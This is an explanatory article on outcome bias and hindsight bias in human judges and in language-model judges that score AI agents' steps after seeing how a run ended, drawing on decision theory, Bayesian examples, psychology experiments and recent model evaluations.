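# Outcome bias and hindsight bias in people and language models that judge decisions after the result

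## Decisions, results and judges who know how things ended

Outcome bias and hindsight bias are errors people make when they judge a decision after learning how it turned out. Outcome bias is rating a decision higher or lower because of its result, even though the result adds no information about how good the decision was. Hindsight bias is thinking a result was more foreseeable than it was because you know it happened. Psychologists described hindsight bias in the 1970s and outcome bias in the 1980s. Both now matter in practice to developers of AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task by itself. Developers give an agent's finished runs to a language model, ask it which steps were good or bad, and use its verdicts to train the agent or to write notes for its next attempt.

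An agent has to export a file and can call either of two tools. Tool A succeeds in 90% of runs and tool B in 60%. They cost the same, and the agent knows both success rates. It calls A, and A fails. How should a fair judge assess the choice?

The agent was right to call A. Over 100 such runs, always calling A would lead to 10 failures on average, compared with 40 for always calling B. Nothing the agent knew at the time indicated that this run would fail. Somebody may now have to redo the export by hand, but a judge who marks the choice down because the run failed is expecting the agent to have known in advance which runs would fail.

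A fair judge rates decision quality, which is how good a choice was given only what the decision-maker knew when making it. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, start from the premise that information that arrives only after a decision is irrelevant to its quality. They quote Edwards, who called a decision "a bet", to be rated by the stakes and the odds. Ronald Howard, who named the field of decision analysis in 1964, also says in Stanford Engineering's *Stanford Professor Ron Howard shares honors for pioneering ‘decision analysis’* that the quality of an outcome is no basis for rating the decision that came before it. Decision analysts find this principle elementary, but it is harder to apply than to understand.

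In the example, a judge with outcome bias accepts that A had a 10% chance of failing but still rates the choice lower than if A had worked. A judge with hindsight bias, after seeing A fail, might put that chance at 25% and feel that the agent should have seen the failure coming.

Outcome bias and hindsight bias can each occur without the other. If a judge estimates that A fails 25% of the time, A is still the better tool because B fails 40% of the time, and a judge who reasons consistently will still call the choice right. Hindsight bias alone makes a good choice look bad only when the judge's estimate for A rises above 40%. Baron and Hershey describe two routes from the result to the rating, one direct and one through the judged probability. They told their subjects the odds to close the second route, but the result still changed the ratings. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a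 reprint of a 1975 paper, provides evidence that the result affects the judged probability, which is the first step in the second route. It reports that people who learn an outcome give it a higher probability than people who do not, and are largely unaware of the shift.

Hindsight bias should have little effect when a run's log includes the odds. Most real runs have no such log, so the judge has to guess afterwards how likely a website was to change its layout or a search to return nothing.

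A poor decision can also turn out well by luck. Suppose the agent calls B for no reason and B works. The same two errors now make the decision look better than it was. This case may also be harder to catch, because people seldom look for faults in something that worked. Baron and Hershey remark that commissions of inquiry do not usually study policies that turned out well.

The example deliberately leaves out cases in which a failure would be evidence about which tool to choose, such as when the judge doesn't know the tools' records or when one failure suggests that A is down for the day. Here the record is long, the agent and the judge both have it, and failures are independent. If the log holds 200 runs of A with 180 successes, one more failure lowers A's success rate from 90% to 89.6%, which is no reason to switch to B. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, built 256 synthetic tasks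 on nearly this pattern. The better tool had a recorded success rate between 80% and 93%, the worse one between 50% and 70%, and the log covered at least 180 runs of each. The study included a task only if the better tool would stay at least ten percentage points ahead after one more failure of its own and one more success for the other tool.

### Agents, runs and a single reward at the end

A language model takes in text and produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop. The model receives a task and writes an action, such as a search query, a click or a tool call. Ordinary software executes the action and returns the result. The model reads the result and writes the next action, until it declares the task finished or hits a limit.

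*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formal version. The agent's state, s, is what it has seen and done so far. The policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each possible action a in that state. In a language-model agent the policy is the model itself, so changing the model's weights changes the policy. The trajectory is the record of a run's observations and actions in order (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂ and so on) and its final result. Training adjusts the model to raise the average reward over its trajectories.

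In most of these tasks, the reward is a single number given at the end of the run, such as 1 if the export went through and 0 if it did not. Researchers call such a reward sparse. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, puts agent runs at 10 to more than 100 turns. In one software-engineering setup it cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each step contributed to the final result.

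A sparse reward does not solve that problem. A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the agent attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If six of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.75. In its simplest form, the method then gives every token of a successful attempt a signal of +0.25 and every token of a failed one −0.75. In a failed attempt, the unlucky call to A at turn 3, a careful check at turn 10 and a real blunder at turn 20 would all get −0.75, so the signal does not distinguish good steps from bad ones within an attempt.

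Much of this averages out, but only over a great many runs. A succeeds nine times in ten, so its calls mostly appear in runs that receive a positive signal. By Zhang's rough estimate, the signal-to-noise ratio per action is about a hundred times lower in a 100-turn run with a yes-or-no reward than in a single-turn task.

Developers can get a finer signal without asking anybody's opinion, for example by going back to a given step, letting the agent continue from there several times, and counting how often it succeeds. This multiplies the number of runs and works only where they can restore the situation at that step. vivo AI Lab's *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that operates phone apps and trains on hundreds of real phones with live accounts and networks. Developers can't return such a phone to its state before a tap. Human experts could label the steps, but Tan and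 colleagues count the cost among the main obstacles to this kind of supervision.

The remaining option is a language model, which can read a transcript and judge every line. Zhang regards this as having no direct counterpart in older reinforcement learning. It requires fewer resources than the alternatives, and developers have a good reason to show the model how the run ended. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *CriticSearch* that a step is easier to score, and the score more reliable, when the model can see the correct answer and the later turns. It is indeed much easier to see that a search led nowhere after reading the next five turns. But knowing the ending also produces both outcome bias and hindsight bias in people.

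### What a hindsight judge reads and returns

A hindsight judge is a language model that scores the steps of a trajectory after being shown how it ended. Its input is the task, the steps, the result and sometimes the correct answer. Its output varies more than its input does.

Many systems use a score for each step. The judge in *CriticSearch* reads the question, the complete trajectory of an agent that answers by searching, and the correct answer. It labels every search Good or Bad, and training combines these labels, converted to ones and zeros, with the reward for the final answer. In one published example, the judge marks down redundant searches even though the agent answers correctly, so its labels need not copy the result. The phone agent's judge gets the user's goal, all of the agent's outputs and actions, and the screen at every step, including the last. It returns +1 for a necessary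 step, 0 for a harmless but useless one, and −1 for one that pushed the task off course. These ratings go into the same update as the score for the whole run.

Such scores can also be used without changing the model's weights, as in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026). After each run, an evaluator model scores every step by its contribution to the success of the task. The system then stores each situation and action along with the sum of the scores from that step on, counting later scores for less. When a similar situation comes up, the system uses the stored values to raise the probability of actions that did better than the local average and lower the probability of the rest. A single undeserved low score for calling A could matter a good deal if the memory holds few similar cases.

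Other developers want the judge to assign blame. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure logs from 127 systems in which several agents work together, and asked language models which agent was responsible and at which step the decisive error occurred. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the task as predicting, from a transcript of n steps that ended in a wrong answer, the earliest step whose error ultimately caused the failure. This definition doesn't suit the two-tool example. If the only thing that went wrong was A's one-in-ten failure, no step contains an error, but the judge still has to pick one, and the call to A is the obvious candidate. The phone agent's developers handle their failed runs more carefully. Before they blame the model for a failure, they check for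 a network fault, a crashed app or a pop-up, then for a badly written task or a faulty checking rule. They check in that order because a dropped connection and an agent that has lost its place can look almost the same in the transcript.

The output can also be prose. Some agents keep a memory of written lessons and read them before later runs. ReasoningBank, the system whose instructions Nakayashiki borrowed, gives the model one writing instruction after a successful run and a different one after a failed run. The instruction for failures asks for "concrete, actionable recovery procedures". After A fails, the natural response to that request is to advise doing something different, and the most obvious alternative is to call B.

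Not every judge that uses the result is biased, because many of these systems are meant to assess what a step contributed rather than how good the decision was. In the human labels behind *SeekJudge* (2026), a judge for agents that operate computers, a step is wrong only if it harmed the final result or a later step used its wrong output. A detour counts as correct if the agent recovers from it. An annotator can therefore correctly label the same careless click as right in one run and wrong in another, depending on what came after it. In the same sense, the call to A did contribute to the failed export.

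The problem arises in the next step, when training makes a decision less likely because it contributed to a failure. This is the right correction for a blunder but not for a good bet that lost, and both appear as −1 in the log.

After the unlucky call to A, the agent may receive a low score, a named mistake or a sentence of advice. Even if the result distorts this feedback beyond what it legitimately reveals, the distortion may not affect what the agent learns. Suppose a judge gives the tool call +1 when the run succeeds and −1 when it fails. This judge would be as outcome-biased as possible, yet A would average 0.8 and B 0.2, so training over thousands of runs would still favour A. A lesson written after one run is not averaged over many runs. Nakayashiki tests that case directly by giving a fresh session of the same model the tools' full record, the previous result and the lesson, then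 asking it to name the tool it will call first.

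## When a result is evidence about the decision

One failure of A can be a good reason to switch to B or to think worse of the call to A. A lesson that sends the agent to B, or a low score for the call, is a mistake only if the failure gave no good reason for it. So we can't call the effect of a result a bias until we know how large the effect should have been.

Decision analysts have an argument for giving the result zero weight. People rate decisions to make better ones, and advice helps only if it comes before the choice. Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome by itself could improve a decision only if the decision-maker were clairvoyant. The call to A is the same bet whether or not the export works.

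A judge needs to know how bad each failure would be as well as how likely it is. Suppose A leaves a corrupted file behind when it fails, so that redoing the export takes ten minutes, while a failure of B takes one minute to fix. Fixing failures then adds an average of one minute per run for A (10% of ten minutes) and 0.4 minutes for B (40% of one). If time is all that matters, B is now the better tool. An agent that knows all this and calls A has chosen badly, even in the nine runs out of ten where the export works.

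In *Hindsight Evidence*, a law review essay on when courts should consider outcomes, Wittlin (2016) describes a father who manages his children's money, takes half of it to a casino and bets it all on black at roulette. He has a 52.6% chance of losing. Whether he wins can't help a court decide if the bet was prudent, because the court already knows the odds and only has to decide how much risk a person in his position may take.

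### Results as clues to what the judge cannot see

Few judges know the odds of a decision as well as a roulette player knows the odds of a bet. Baron and Hershey call information Actor Information if only the decision-maker has it, Judge Information if only the judge has it, and Joint Information if both have it. The result is Judge Information. If the decision-maker knew things that the judge doesn't, the result can be a clue to what those things were.

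Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, used this point to argue that other research had not established that judging by results is a bias. Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, quotes their central claim that when the decision-maker has, or ought to have, more information than the judge, the outcome can be "a valid, albeit imperfect, indicator of decision quality". The "ought to have" case includes an agent that could have checked whether A was running and didn't.

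Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism rests on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent. In its plain form, this is the fallacy of arguing that because bad choices lead to failures, a failure must come from a bad choice. The objection would apply to a judge who inferred a bad choice from the failure alone. A judge who uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, avoids the fallacy by also considering how often good choices fail.

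Take a judge who learns that the export failed but can't see which tool the agent called, and who thought A and B equally likely beforehand. The probability that the agent called A is now

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.05 / 0.25 = 20%.

If the export had worked, it would be

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 60%.

In 100 runs, 50 with each tool, A fails 5 times and B fails 20 times, so 5 of the 25 failures come from A. Failure changes the judge's estimate more than success does because B fails four times as often as A, while A succeeds only 1.5 times as often as B. These ratios, called likelihood ratios, measure how strong the evidence is. If both tools failed equally often, the ratio would be one and the judge should not change the estimate.

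This judge is fair to agents overall. Three in four runs succeed, so it gives 60% three times as often as 20%, and its average is still 50%.

Now suppose the judge can see the call to A and both success records. The probability that the agent chose A is 100% both before and after the result, and a failure can't change the odds the agent faced. If the judge still rates the decision lower after a failure, that is outcome bias.

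Wittlin thinks courts too often treat outcomes as irrelevant when they are in the position of the first judge. In one illustration, half of 200 decisions are good. Three quarters of the good ones turn out well, and three quarters of the bad ones turn out badly. Anyone who learns only that a decision turned out badly should raise the probability that it was bad from 50% to 75%. Some kinds of failure are stronger evidence than others. Surgeons who take proper care hardly ever leave a sponge in a patient's abdomen, but heart attacks may occur at more similar rates after good and bad surgery. The sponge is therefore stronger evidence of malpractice, even though the heart attack may do more harm.

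In *Sherrod v. Berry*, a police officer shot and killed a driver who had reached into his coat, and a search found no weapon. Most of the appeals judges considered the lack of a weapon irrelevant because the officer could not have known about it when he fired. The dissenters thought it could help a jury decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer's account. Wittlin separates facts from judgement in such cases, so the lack of a weapon is evidence about what the officer saw but does not help in deciding how much danger justifies a shot.

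People who judge AI agents have an advantage over that jury, because a complete transcript contains the observations the agent had when it acted. Sanchirico says a judge can reasonably use a result to infer what someone else knew if that person may have been in a position to know the odds and may now be unable or unwilling to reveal everything. A complete transcript largely removes the second condition. Wittlin makes the related point that an outcome counts for less when the court has better evidence, much as an eyewitness adds little once there is a video. This argument is weaker if the judge gets only a summary or a transcript with shortened tool outputs. Even a complete transcript doesn't show what the model learned in training, such as which websites tend to break.

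Judges who see only failed runs, as in failure attribution, have to choose their starting probability carefully. Courts have the same problem, because every negligence case involves an injury. Wittlin cites Richard Posner and Edward Cheng for the view that a fair court should start from even odds. Wittlin would have jurors start from how common negligence is in general and then adjust for the injury. Either way, the judge should count the failure only once. If agents use A and B equally often and B fails four times as often, 80% of failed runs used B. A judge who starts from that 80% and then updates on the failure again will end up at 94%.

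### Results as clues about the odds

A judge who has seen everything the agent saw may still have misread it. Hedden, in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, uses this to defend some of what psychologists call hindsight bias. You might have raw data on a chemical and a rare cancer but not remember how to write down one step of the calculation. One way of writing it gives a 0.999 probability of cancer after exposure, the other gives 0.001, and you can't tell which is right. If you then learn that an exposed person got the cancer, you should be nearly certain that 0.999 was the right answer, even though the original data haven't changed.

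Language models that judge long transcripts must often be in a milder version of this position. Suppose an agent clicked an unlabelled button and something broke. The judge sees the same screen the agent saw but isn't sure how risky the click looked, and the breakage is some reason to think that there were warning signs. Hedden's defence is explicitly partial, since people can shift their judgments too far or shift them because they want closure. The defence also applies only when the judge is really uncertain about what the evidence supported, and there is very little such uncertainty when the log gives a 90% success rate over hundreds of runs.

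The record itself may be out of date, and then a failure is evidence about the tool. Suppose there is a 5% chance that A is down for the day, in which case every call to it fails, and that otherwise the 90% rate still holds. The agent and the judge both know this. The first call to A works with probability 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%, so A is clearly the right choice. After one failure, the probability that A is down is

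0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 34%.

The next call to A would work about 59% of the time (0.655 × 0.9), just below B's 60%. So the agent should switch, and a lesson to use B for the rest of the day would be good advice, even though calling A first was the right decision. If the chance of an outage had been 1%, the next call to A would work about 82% of the time, and a lesson to switch would be wrong.

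Baron and Hershey used a similar situation in one experiment. A student picks one of two decks and wins money if the card drawn is red. One deck is half red, and the other is a "mystery deck" whose mix nobody knows. The dealer puts the card back and reshuffles, and the student chooses again. A card from the mystery deck is evidence about its mix, so a black card is a reason to try the ordinary deck next and a red card is a reason to stay. The student already knows the ordinary deck's mix, so drawing a black card from it is no reason to switch.

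A result can therefore justify changing what to do next without changing whether the original choice was good. A judge that returns one number per step for training the agent cannot express these two judgments separately.

### What an outcome-swap test measures

An outcome-swap test compares a judge's ratings of the same decision when it is shown with a good result and with a bad one. The difference measures outcome bias alone only if an ideal judge would give both versions the same rating, and changing just the last line of a transcript is not enough to ensure that.

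The judge needs everything relevant that the agent knew, with the odds and the stakes stated explicitly. The odds have to be known well enough that the judge learns nothing about them from one more result. The two versions should also differ only in how the chance event turned out. If the failed version contains an error message saying the service closed last month, the judge has learned something about A that the other version left out. Baron and Hershey add that judges may not believe what the experimenter tells them about the decision-maker's information. They count the resulting effect as bias too, unless the judge has a good reason not to believe it.

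The wording of the question also matters, because asking who was responsible for an accident is different from asking how good the thinking was. Baron and Hershey accept that it often makes sense to punish people more for worse consequences, because the severity of the harm is a clue to how negligent they were and because a general rule may set clearer precedents. A judge asked what a step contributed should also score the two versions differently, so a test for outcome bias has to ask how good the decision was.

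If the test leaves out something the agent knew, its designer has to work out how much an ideal judge would change their rating of the decision after learning the result. For the two tools, that depends heavily on what the judge can see and how much they trust the agent.

| What the judge knows | Probability of A after a failure | Probability of A after a success | Correct difference |
|---|---|---|---|
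| Tool hidden, A and B equally likely | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| Tool hidden, agent picks A nine times in ten | 69% | 93% | 24 points |
| Tool and settled records visible | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

If a judge answers 10% and 80% for the first row, the answers differ by 70 points, 30 more than the evidence supports. A judge who answers 50% both times has ignored useful evidence but would look unbiased in a careless test. Most real transcripts don't have known odds, so a swap test on them can't distinguish bias from sensible updating.

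### How much of an agent's result is luck

The odds in these examples are invented. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) measured one source of luck in real agent runs, using AgentClinic, a benchmark in which a language model plays a doctor. The model questions a simulated patient, can order tests, and gives a final diagnosis, which a grader compares with the correct one.

For each of four models, the researchers took 20 cases that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, with 10 finished runs per case. They restored each run to the point just before the diagnosis and had the same model write that last turn ten more times. This gave 2,000 new diagnoses per model, from 200 interviews. If the interview determines the result, all ten new diagnoses from the same interview should get the same grade.

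| Model | Runs where all ten diagnoses got the same grade | Runs where three to seven of the ten were correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 40% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 28% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking | 61% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 95% | 3% |

In about a third of GPT-5-mini's runs, the same questions and test results could easily have led to either a right or a wrong grade for the diagnosis. If a hindsight judge marks down the questions in such a run because the diagnosis was wrong, the lower mark largely reflects chance.

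Randomness of this kind also makes the result weaker evidence about the earlier steps. Suppose a careful interview leads to the right diagnosis 95% of the time and a careless one 40% of the time. A wrong diagnosis is then 12 times as likely after a careless interview. If an unreliable last step lowers the success rate of careful interviews to 70% and leaves careless ones at 40%, a wrong diagnosis is only twice as likely after a careless interview.

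Gill and colleagues also calculated how well anyone could tell successes from failures by reading the interviews. They assumed an ideal reader who knows each interview's exact chance of ending in a correct diagnosis. Given one successful and one failed run of the same case, this reader would rank the successful one higher 89% to 95% of the time for the three less consistent models, and 99% of the time for GPT-5.6-Terra. Because the cases were all the same kind of task, the researchers attribute the difference to how reliably each model turns its own evidence into a diagnosis.

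These figures don't measure the share of luck in agents' results generally. The study left out cases that a model always or never solved, where the last turn has less room to affect the result. It also resampled only that turn, so it didn't measure luck in what the patient happened to mention. Variation in the last turn counts as luck only when the earlier steps are being judged. If a model has the right evidence and writes down the wrong disease, a judge can fairly blame the last turn for the mistake.

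A correct diagnosis can be weak evidence about the earlier steps too. When Gill and colleagues reran the cases without letting the model order tests, they found no confirmed drop in success of more than ten points in 62% of cases for DeepSeek-V3.2, 72% for Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking and 83% for GPT-5-mini. The models could often reach the answer from what they already knew about medicine, so a correct answer was weak evidence that they had ordered the right tests.

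The study also covers two benchmarks for customer service and tool use, where the grade depends on what the agent's calls did rather than on a final written answer. Simple classifiers trained on each task separated successful from failed runs better on these benchmarks than on the medical cases, with best scores of 0.86 to 0.95 against 0.77 to 0.85 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). But a result that is predictable from the transcript may still be bad luck. The classifiers use what the tools returned as well as what the agent did, and an error message from A strongly predicts a failed export even when calling A was the right choice.

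## How knowing the result changes its judged probability

Suppose an agent tries to export a file from a website whose reliability nobody has measured. The transcript records a page that loaded slowly, a login that worked the first time and a button that had moved since the last run, and then the export fails.

A judge who stops reading before the failure sees two mild warnings (a slow page and a moved button) and one good sign (a smooth login), and might put the chance of failure at 15%. A judge who knows the run failed looks for the cause, so the slow page and the moved button now look like early signs of trouble, and the smooth login no longer seems to matter. When asked how likely the failure looked beforehand, this judge has only the new reading of the evidence to work from, and may say 40%. Trying to ignore the failure may not help much, because the slow page will still look like an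 early sign of trouble.

Hindsight bias appears in many settings. *Complexity in simulation-based education* cites a review that counted over 800 articles on it, and lists studies of malpractice claims, elections, financial forecasts and accident investigations. *Postdiction* gives the example of President Nixon's surprise visit to China. Looking back, people overestimated how well they could have predicted the restoration of relations between the two countries, compared with the predictions they had made at the time.

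### Experiments with people

Fischhoff's 1975 paper contains the classic demonstration. Students read a short passage about a war in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group learned nothing about how it ended. Each of four other groups read that a different one of the four possible outcomes had happened. Everyone then used the passage to estimate how likely each outcome had been.

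| Outcome | Estimate by students who knew no outcome | Estimate by students who read that this outcome happened | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% | 23.4 points |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% | 17.1 points |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% | 15.7 points |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% | 14.7 points |

At most one of the four reports could be true, so knowing more history can't explain why all four estimates rose. The students also rated how relevant each fact in the passage was, and their ratings depended on which outcome they had read. This is evidence that people reinterpret the case once they know the result.

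Some of the shift may be legitimate, by Hedden's argument, if readers aren't sure what probability the passage supports. If a reader's uncertainty about the right probability has mean m and variance v, then by Bayes' rule, learning that the outcome happened should raise the estimate from m to m + v/m. A reader who finds 24% and 44% equally plausible for a British victory should move up by about 3 points. To justify the full 23 points, the reader would have to find 6% and 62% equally plausible.

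Fischhoff's second experiment avoids most of this difficulty. He told students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome, so the question was what they would have said, regardless of what the passage really supported. Students who knew an outcome still gave it a higher probability than students who didn't.

Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and Prospective Hindsight Bias*, repeated that second experiment with nearly 900 people. Those who knew the outcome gave it a higher probability than those who didn't, by about 0.6 standard deviations on average. If the answers follow a bell curve, about 73% of people who know the outcome give it a higher probability than the average person who doesn't. Without bias, this would be 50%. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies with a wider range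 of designs and found a smaller average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, or about 65% by the same calculation.

Knowing the result can change the verdict in a court case. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, gave two groups parallel evidence about a city's precautions against a river flood. One group acted as officials at a hearing before any flood and decided whether the city should pay for more protection. The other acted as jurors after a flood and decided whether the city had been negligent not to pay for it. In the first group, 24% wanted the precaution, but 57% of the second group called the city negligent for not taking it.

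The jurors also gave a higher probability of a flood, so at least part of the difference in verdicts seems to come from their higher estimate of the risk. Some of it may come from their different roles. A juror has a flooded owner to compensate and an official has a budget to protect, so they could reach different verdicts even if they estimated the same risk.

### Which explanations could apply to a model

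Psychologists have explained hindsight bias by memory, sense-making and motivation, and *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) reviews all three. More than one of these explanations can be true, but some apply better to a language model than others.

According to the memory explanation, learning a result distorts people's recollection of what they thought before. This fits the Nixon example, where people had made real predictions and then misjudged what they had predicted. It fits most model judges poorly, because developers usually call the judge once, with the finished run, so it has no earlier estimate to recall. If the judge did give an estimate earlier in the same conversation, the exact number is normally still in its input.

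Sense-making is a more plausible explanation. People connect the result to whatever facts could have caused it, and once they have a good causal story, the result feels as if it had to happen. A model also has both the facts and the result in its context when it writes its verdict, and asking it to explain a failure encourages this kind of story. The position of the result in the prompt may matter too. Most language models process text from left to right, so a result at the top can influence how the model encodes every later step as well as the verdict, while a result at the end can influence only the verdict.

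People may also have motives for hindsight bias, since they like the world to be orderly and like to think that they knew the result all along. A model that judges somebody else's run has no obvious reason to share these motives, but it can reproduce the bias without them. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) think human biases probably enter models through human-written text and training on human feedback.

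A language model may also answer a different question from the one the researcher meant. If a prompt reports that an export failed and then asks how likely the failure was, the model may answer 100% because the failure happened. This would look like extreme hindsight bias in the data, even though the model had only misread the question.

### When the prompt contains the result

Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models for 30 biases, including hindsight bias. For each bias, they wrote two templates that differed only in the part meant to trigger it. GPT-4o filled in the details for 200 management scenarios, five times each, which gave 1,000 tests per bias. Each model answered the two versions in separate calls. All 30 biases appeared in at least some of the models.

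That finding is weaker than it may sound, since "at least some" could mean a few models out of 20. The score also doesn't measure how many percentage points a model's estimate moved. It is the difference between the two answers' distances from a reference value, divided by the larger distance. Before any scaling, a one-step difference scores 1 if the distances are one and zero steps, but 0.1 if they are ten and nine. The tested models are also at least two years old.

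Medicine is a natural place to look for the effect because patient records continue after the decision. Matsuura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared models' judgments of partial and complete patient timelines in *Hindsight Bias in Clinical Temporal Reasoning*. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) describes their result as shifts consistent with hindsight bias.

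A complete timeline can also include evidence that arrived after a decision but before the outcome. A scan on day three, for example, may be good evidence about what was wrong with the patient on day one. A reviewer can legitimately use it to say what the patient had, but not what a doctor on day one should have concluded. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) applies this distinction by judging each clinical decision relative to the time it had to be made. When a system with the complete record relies on later evidence, the study classifies this as premature reliance on the future. It counts only explicit cases, so its count is a lower bound.

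A case description can also reflect hindsight if its writer knew the outcome. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) had four models diagnose patients from benchmark case text and from the structured record made when the patient arrived. On 1,091 cases, the models did 11.1 percentage points better with one version of the text than with the arrival record, and 18.1 points better with another. The study describes these gaps as an upper bound on the effect of hindsight, and the text may also help for other reasons, such as containing more detail. But the wording of a case can point to the diagnosis even after a filter has removed the name of the disease. A summary of an agent's run could likewise hint at the result to a judge if whoever wrote it knew how the run ended.

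### A direct test on current models

Jhang's own experiment comes closest to Fischhoff's. It uses 90 short items from a public collection of everyday causes and effects, each with one situation and two possible outcomes. An item might describe a man who drops a glass on a stone floor, with "the glass broke" and "the glass bounced" as the outcomes. The outcomes need not be mutually exclusive, and the experiment tests each one as the reported result. Each question goes to the model in a new call, so no answer can influence another.

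For each outcome, the model first gave a foresight estimate with no result in the prompt. In other calls, the prompt reported the outcome and asked the model to reconstruct a prediction. Some of these prompts also told the model to set the outcome aside and predict "from the situation alone". A last set of prompts reported the outcome and then just repeated the foresight question.

The table shows the average change, in percentage points, from each model's own foresight estimate when the model answered with a single number. Each figure in the column without the instruction is the sum of two of Jhang's published averages.

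| Model and setting | Change with the instruction to set the result aside | Change without the instruction | Average answer to the repeated foresight question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −2.3 | +46.0 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −3.2 | +0.8 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | −1.9 | +9.0 | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | −4.0 | −3.1 | 76% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0 | +49.6 | 93% |
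| Qwen3-8B | −7.8 | +46.4 | 94% |

With the instruction, none of the six showed the human pattern. Before collecting the data, Jhang had registered a test for an upward shift in the first four rows, but all four averages came out slightly below foresight. Each drop was smaller than the 5 points Jhang had set in advance as the smallest change of interest. Fischhoff's students had a similar instruction, and their estimates were still too high.

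The models may be overcorrecting, subtracting a few points too many to offset the rise expected from knowing the result. Jhang doesn't claim this, and names other influences that the experiment can't rule out. The items are public, so the models may have been trained on them. The wording of the reconstruction question may have affected the answers, and the foresight estimates are noisy. The average also covers both outcomes of every item, so a fall for expected results could mask a rise for surprising ones.

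When the instruction was removed, GPT-6.1 Sol, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B raised their estimates by 46 to 50 points, two to three times as much as Fischhoff's students did. The effect of removing the instruction was a preregistered test only for Claude Sonnet 5.5 (3.9 points) and Gemini 3.8 Flash at high reasoning (0.9 points), and it was statistically reliable for both.

The 46-point jump in the table may not be hindsight bias. As the last column shows, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 100% whenever the prompt reported an outcome and repeated the foresight question. That is the correct answer to "did this happen?", which suggests that the model may have treated the retrospective question the same way. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at high reasoning averaged only about 75% on the repeated question, as if they were still forecasting an outcome the prompt had just reported. Gemini 3.8 Flash at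 low reasoning seems to have distinguished the two questions, since it averaged 94% on the repeated question and moved only 9 points on the retrospective one.

The same model can also look biased or unbiased depending on the format of its answer. Jhang also had the models give five estimates with weights and took the weighted average. With the instruction to set the result aside still in place, this moved Gemini 3.8 Flash at high reasoning from 4.0 points below foresight to 0.5 above it. The average for gpt-oss-120b went from no change to 6.2 points above foresight, the same direction as in people, though this comparison was exploratory.

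For judges of agent runs, the condition without the instruction is probably more relevant, because developers show the judge the result so that it will use it. In the two-tool example, the call looks wrong only if the estimate for A rises from 10% to above 40%. A shift of 46 points would therefore reverse the verdict, but a shift of 2 to 9 points would not. It is not known whether either figure carries over from a sentence about everyday life to a 60-turn transcript.

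### When the training data contain the result

A model can also learn a result from its training data, and leaving the result out of the prompt doesn't remove that information. Suppose a developer asks a current model to assess a decision that a bank made in August 2008, and gives it only the figures the bank had at the time. The model was still trained on thousands of accounts of what happened that September.

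Economists call the problem lookahead bias, and they have found ways to detect it without inspecting the model's training data. In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, Sarkar and Vafa (2024) test models on events that nobody could have predicted from the prompt. If a model still predicts them, it must have got the answer from another source. They found signs of this when models predicted election winners from candidates' biographies and when they predicted companies' risk factors from earnings calls. In *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) estimate how likely a prompt is to have appeared in the training data. If a model's forecasts are more accurate on prompts that probably did appear there, some of its apparent skill comes from memory.

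*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) tested 15 models from seven companies to examine what triggers their memory of outcomes. The models received a snapshot of US economic data for one month and wrote eight investment hypotheses, each with a direction. The snapshots covered 258 months from January 2005 to June 2026 and contained only figures published by the snapshot's date, without later revisions.

Jia measured how much more pessimistic a model is about crisis months than about calm ones. The 11 crisis months come from the 2008 financial crisis, the start of the pandemic and the inflation of 2022. The calm months are all those of 2013, 2014 and 2017. Some pessimism about the crisis months is reasonable, because the data already looked bad, so Jia ran the same data with and without the date. If adding the date makes the model more pessimistic about September 2008, the extra pessimism comes from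 information about that period in the model's training data.

Adding the date widened the gap between crisis and calm months in most of the newer models, by 19.3 percentage points for Qwen3.6-27B. Jia also put false dates on real data, 66 months away from the true ones, and the pessimism tended to follow the false date. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the gap was 49.5 points wider when the months were sorted by their false dates than by their true ones. The economic data were the same in both cases, so the difference shows how strongly the model responded to the false date.

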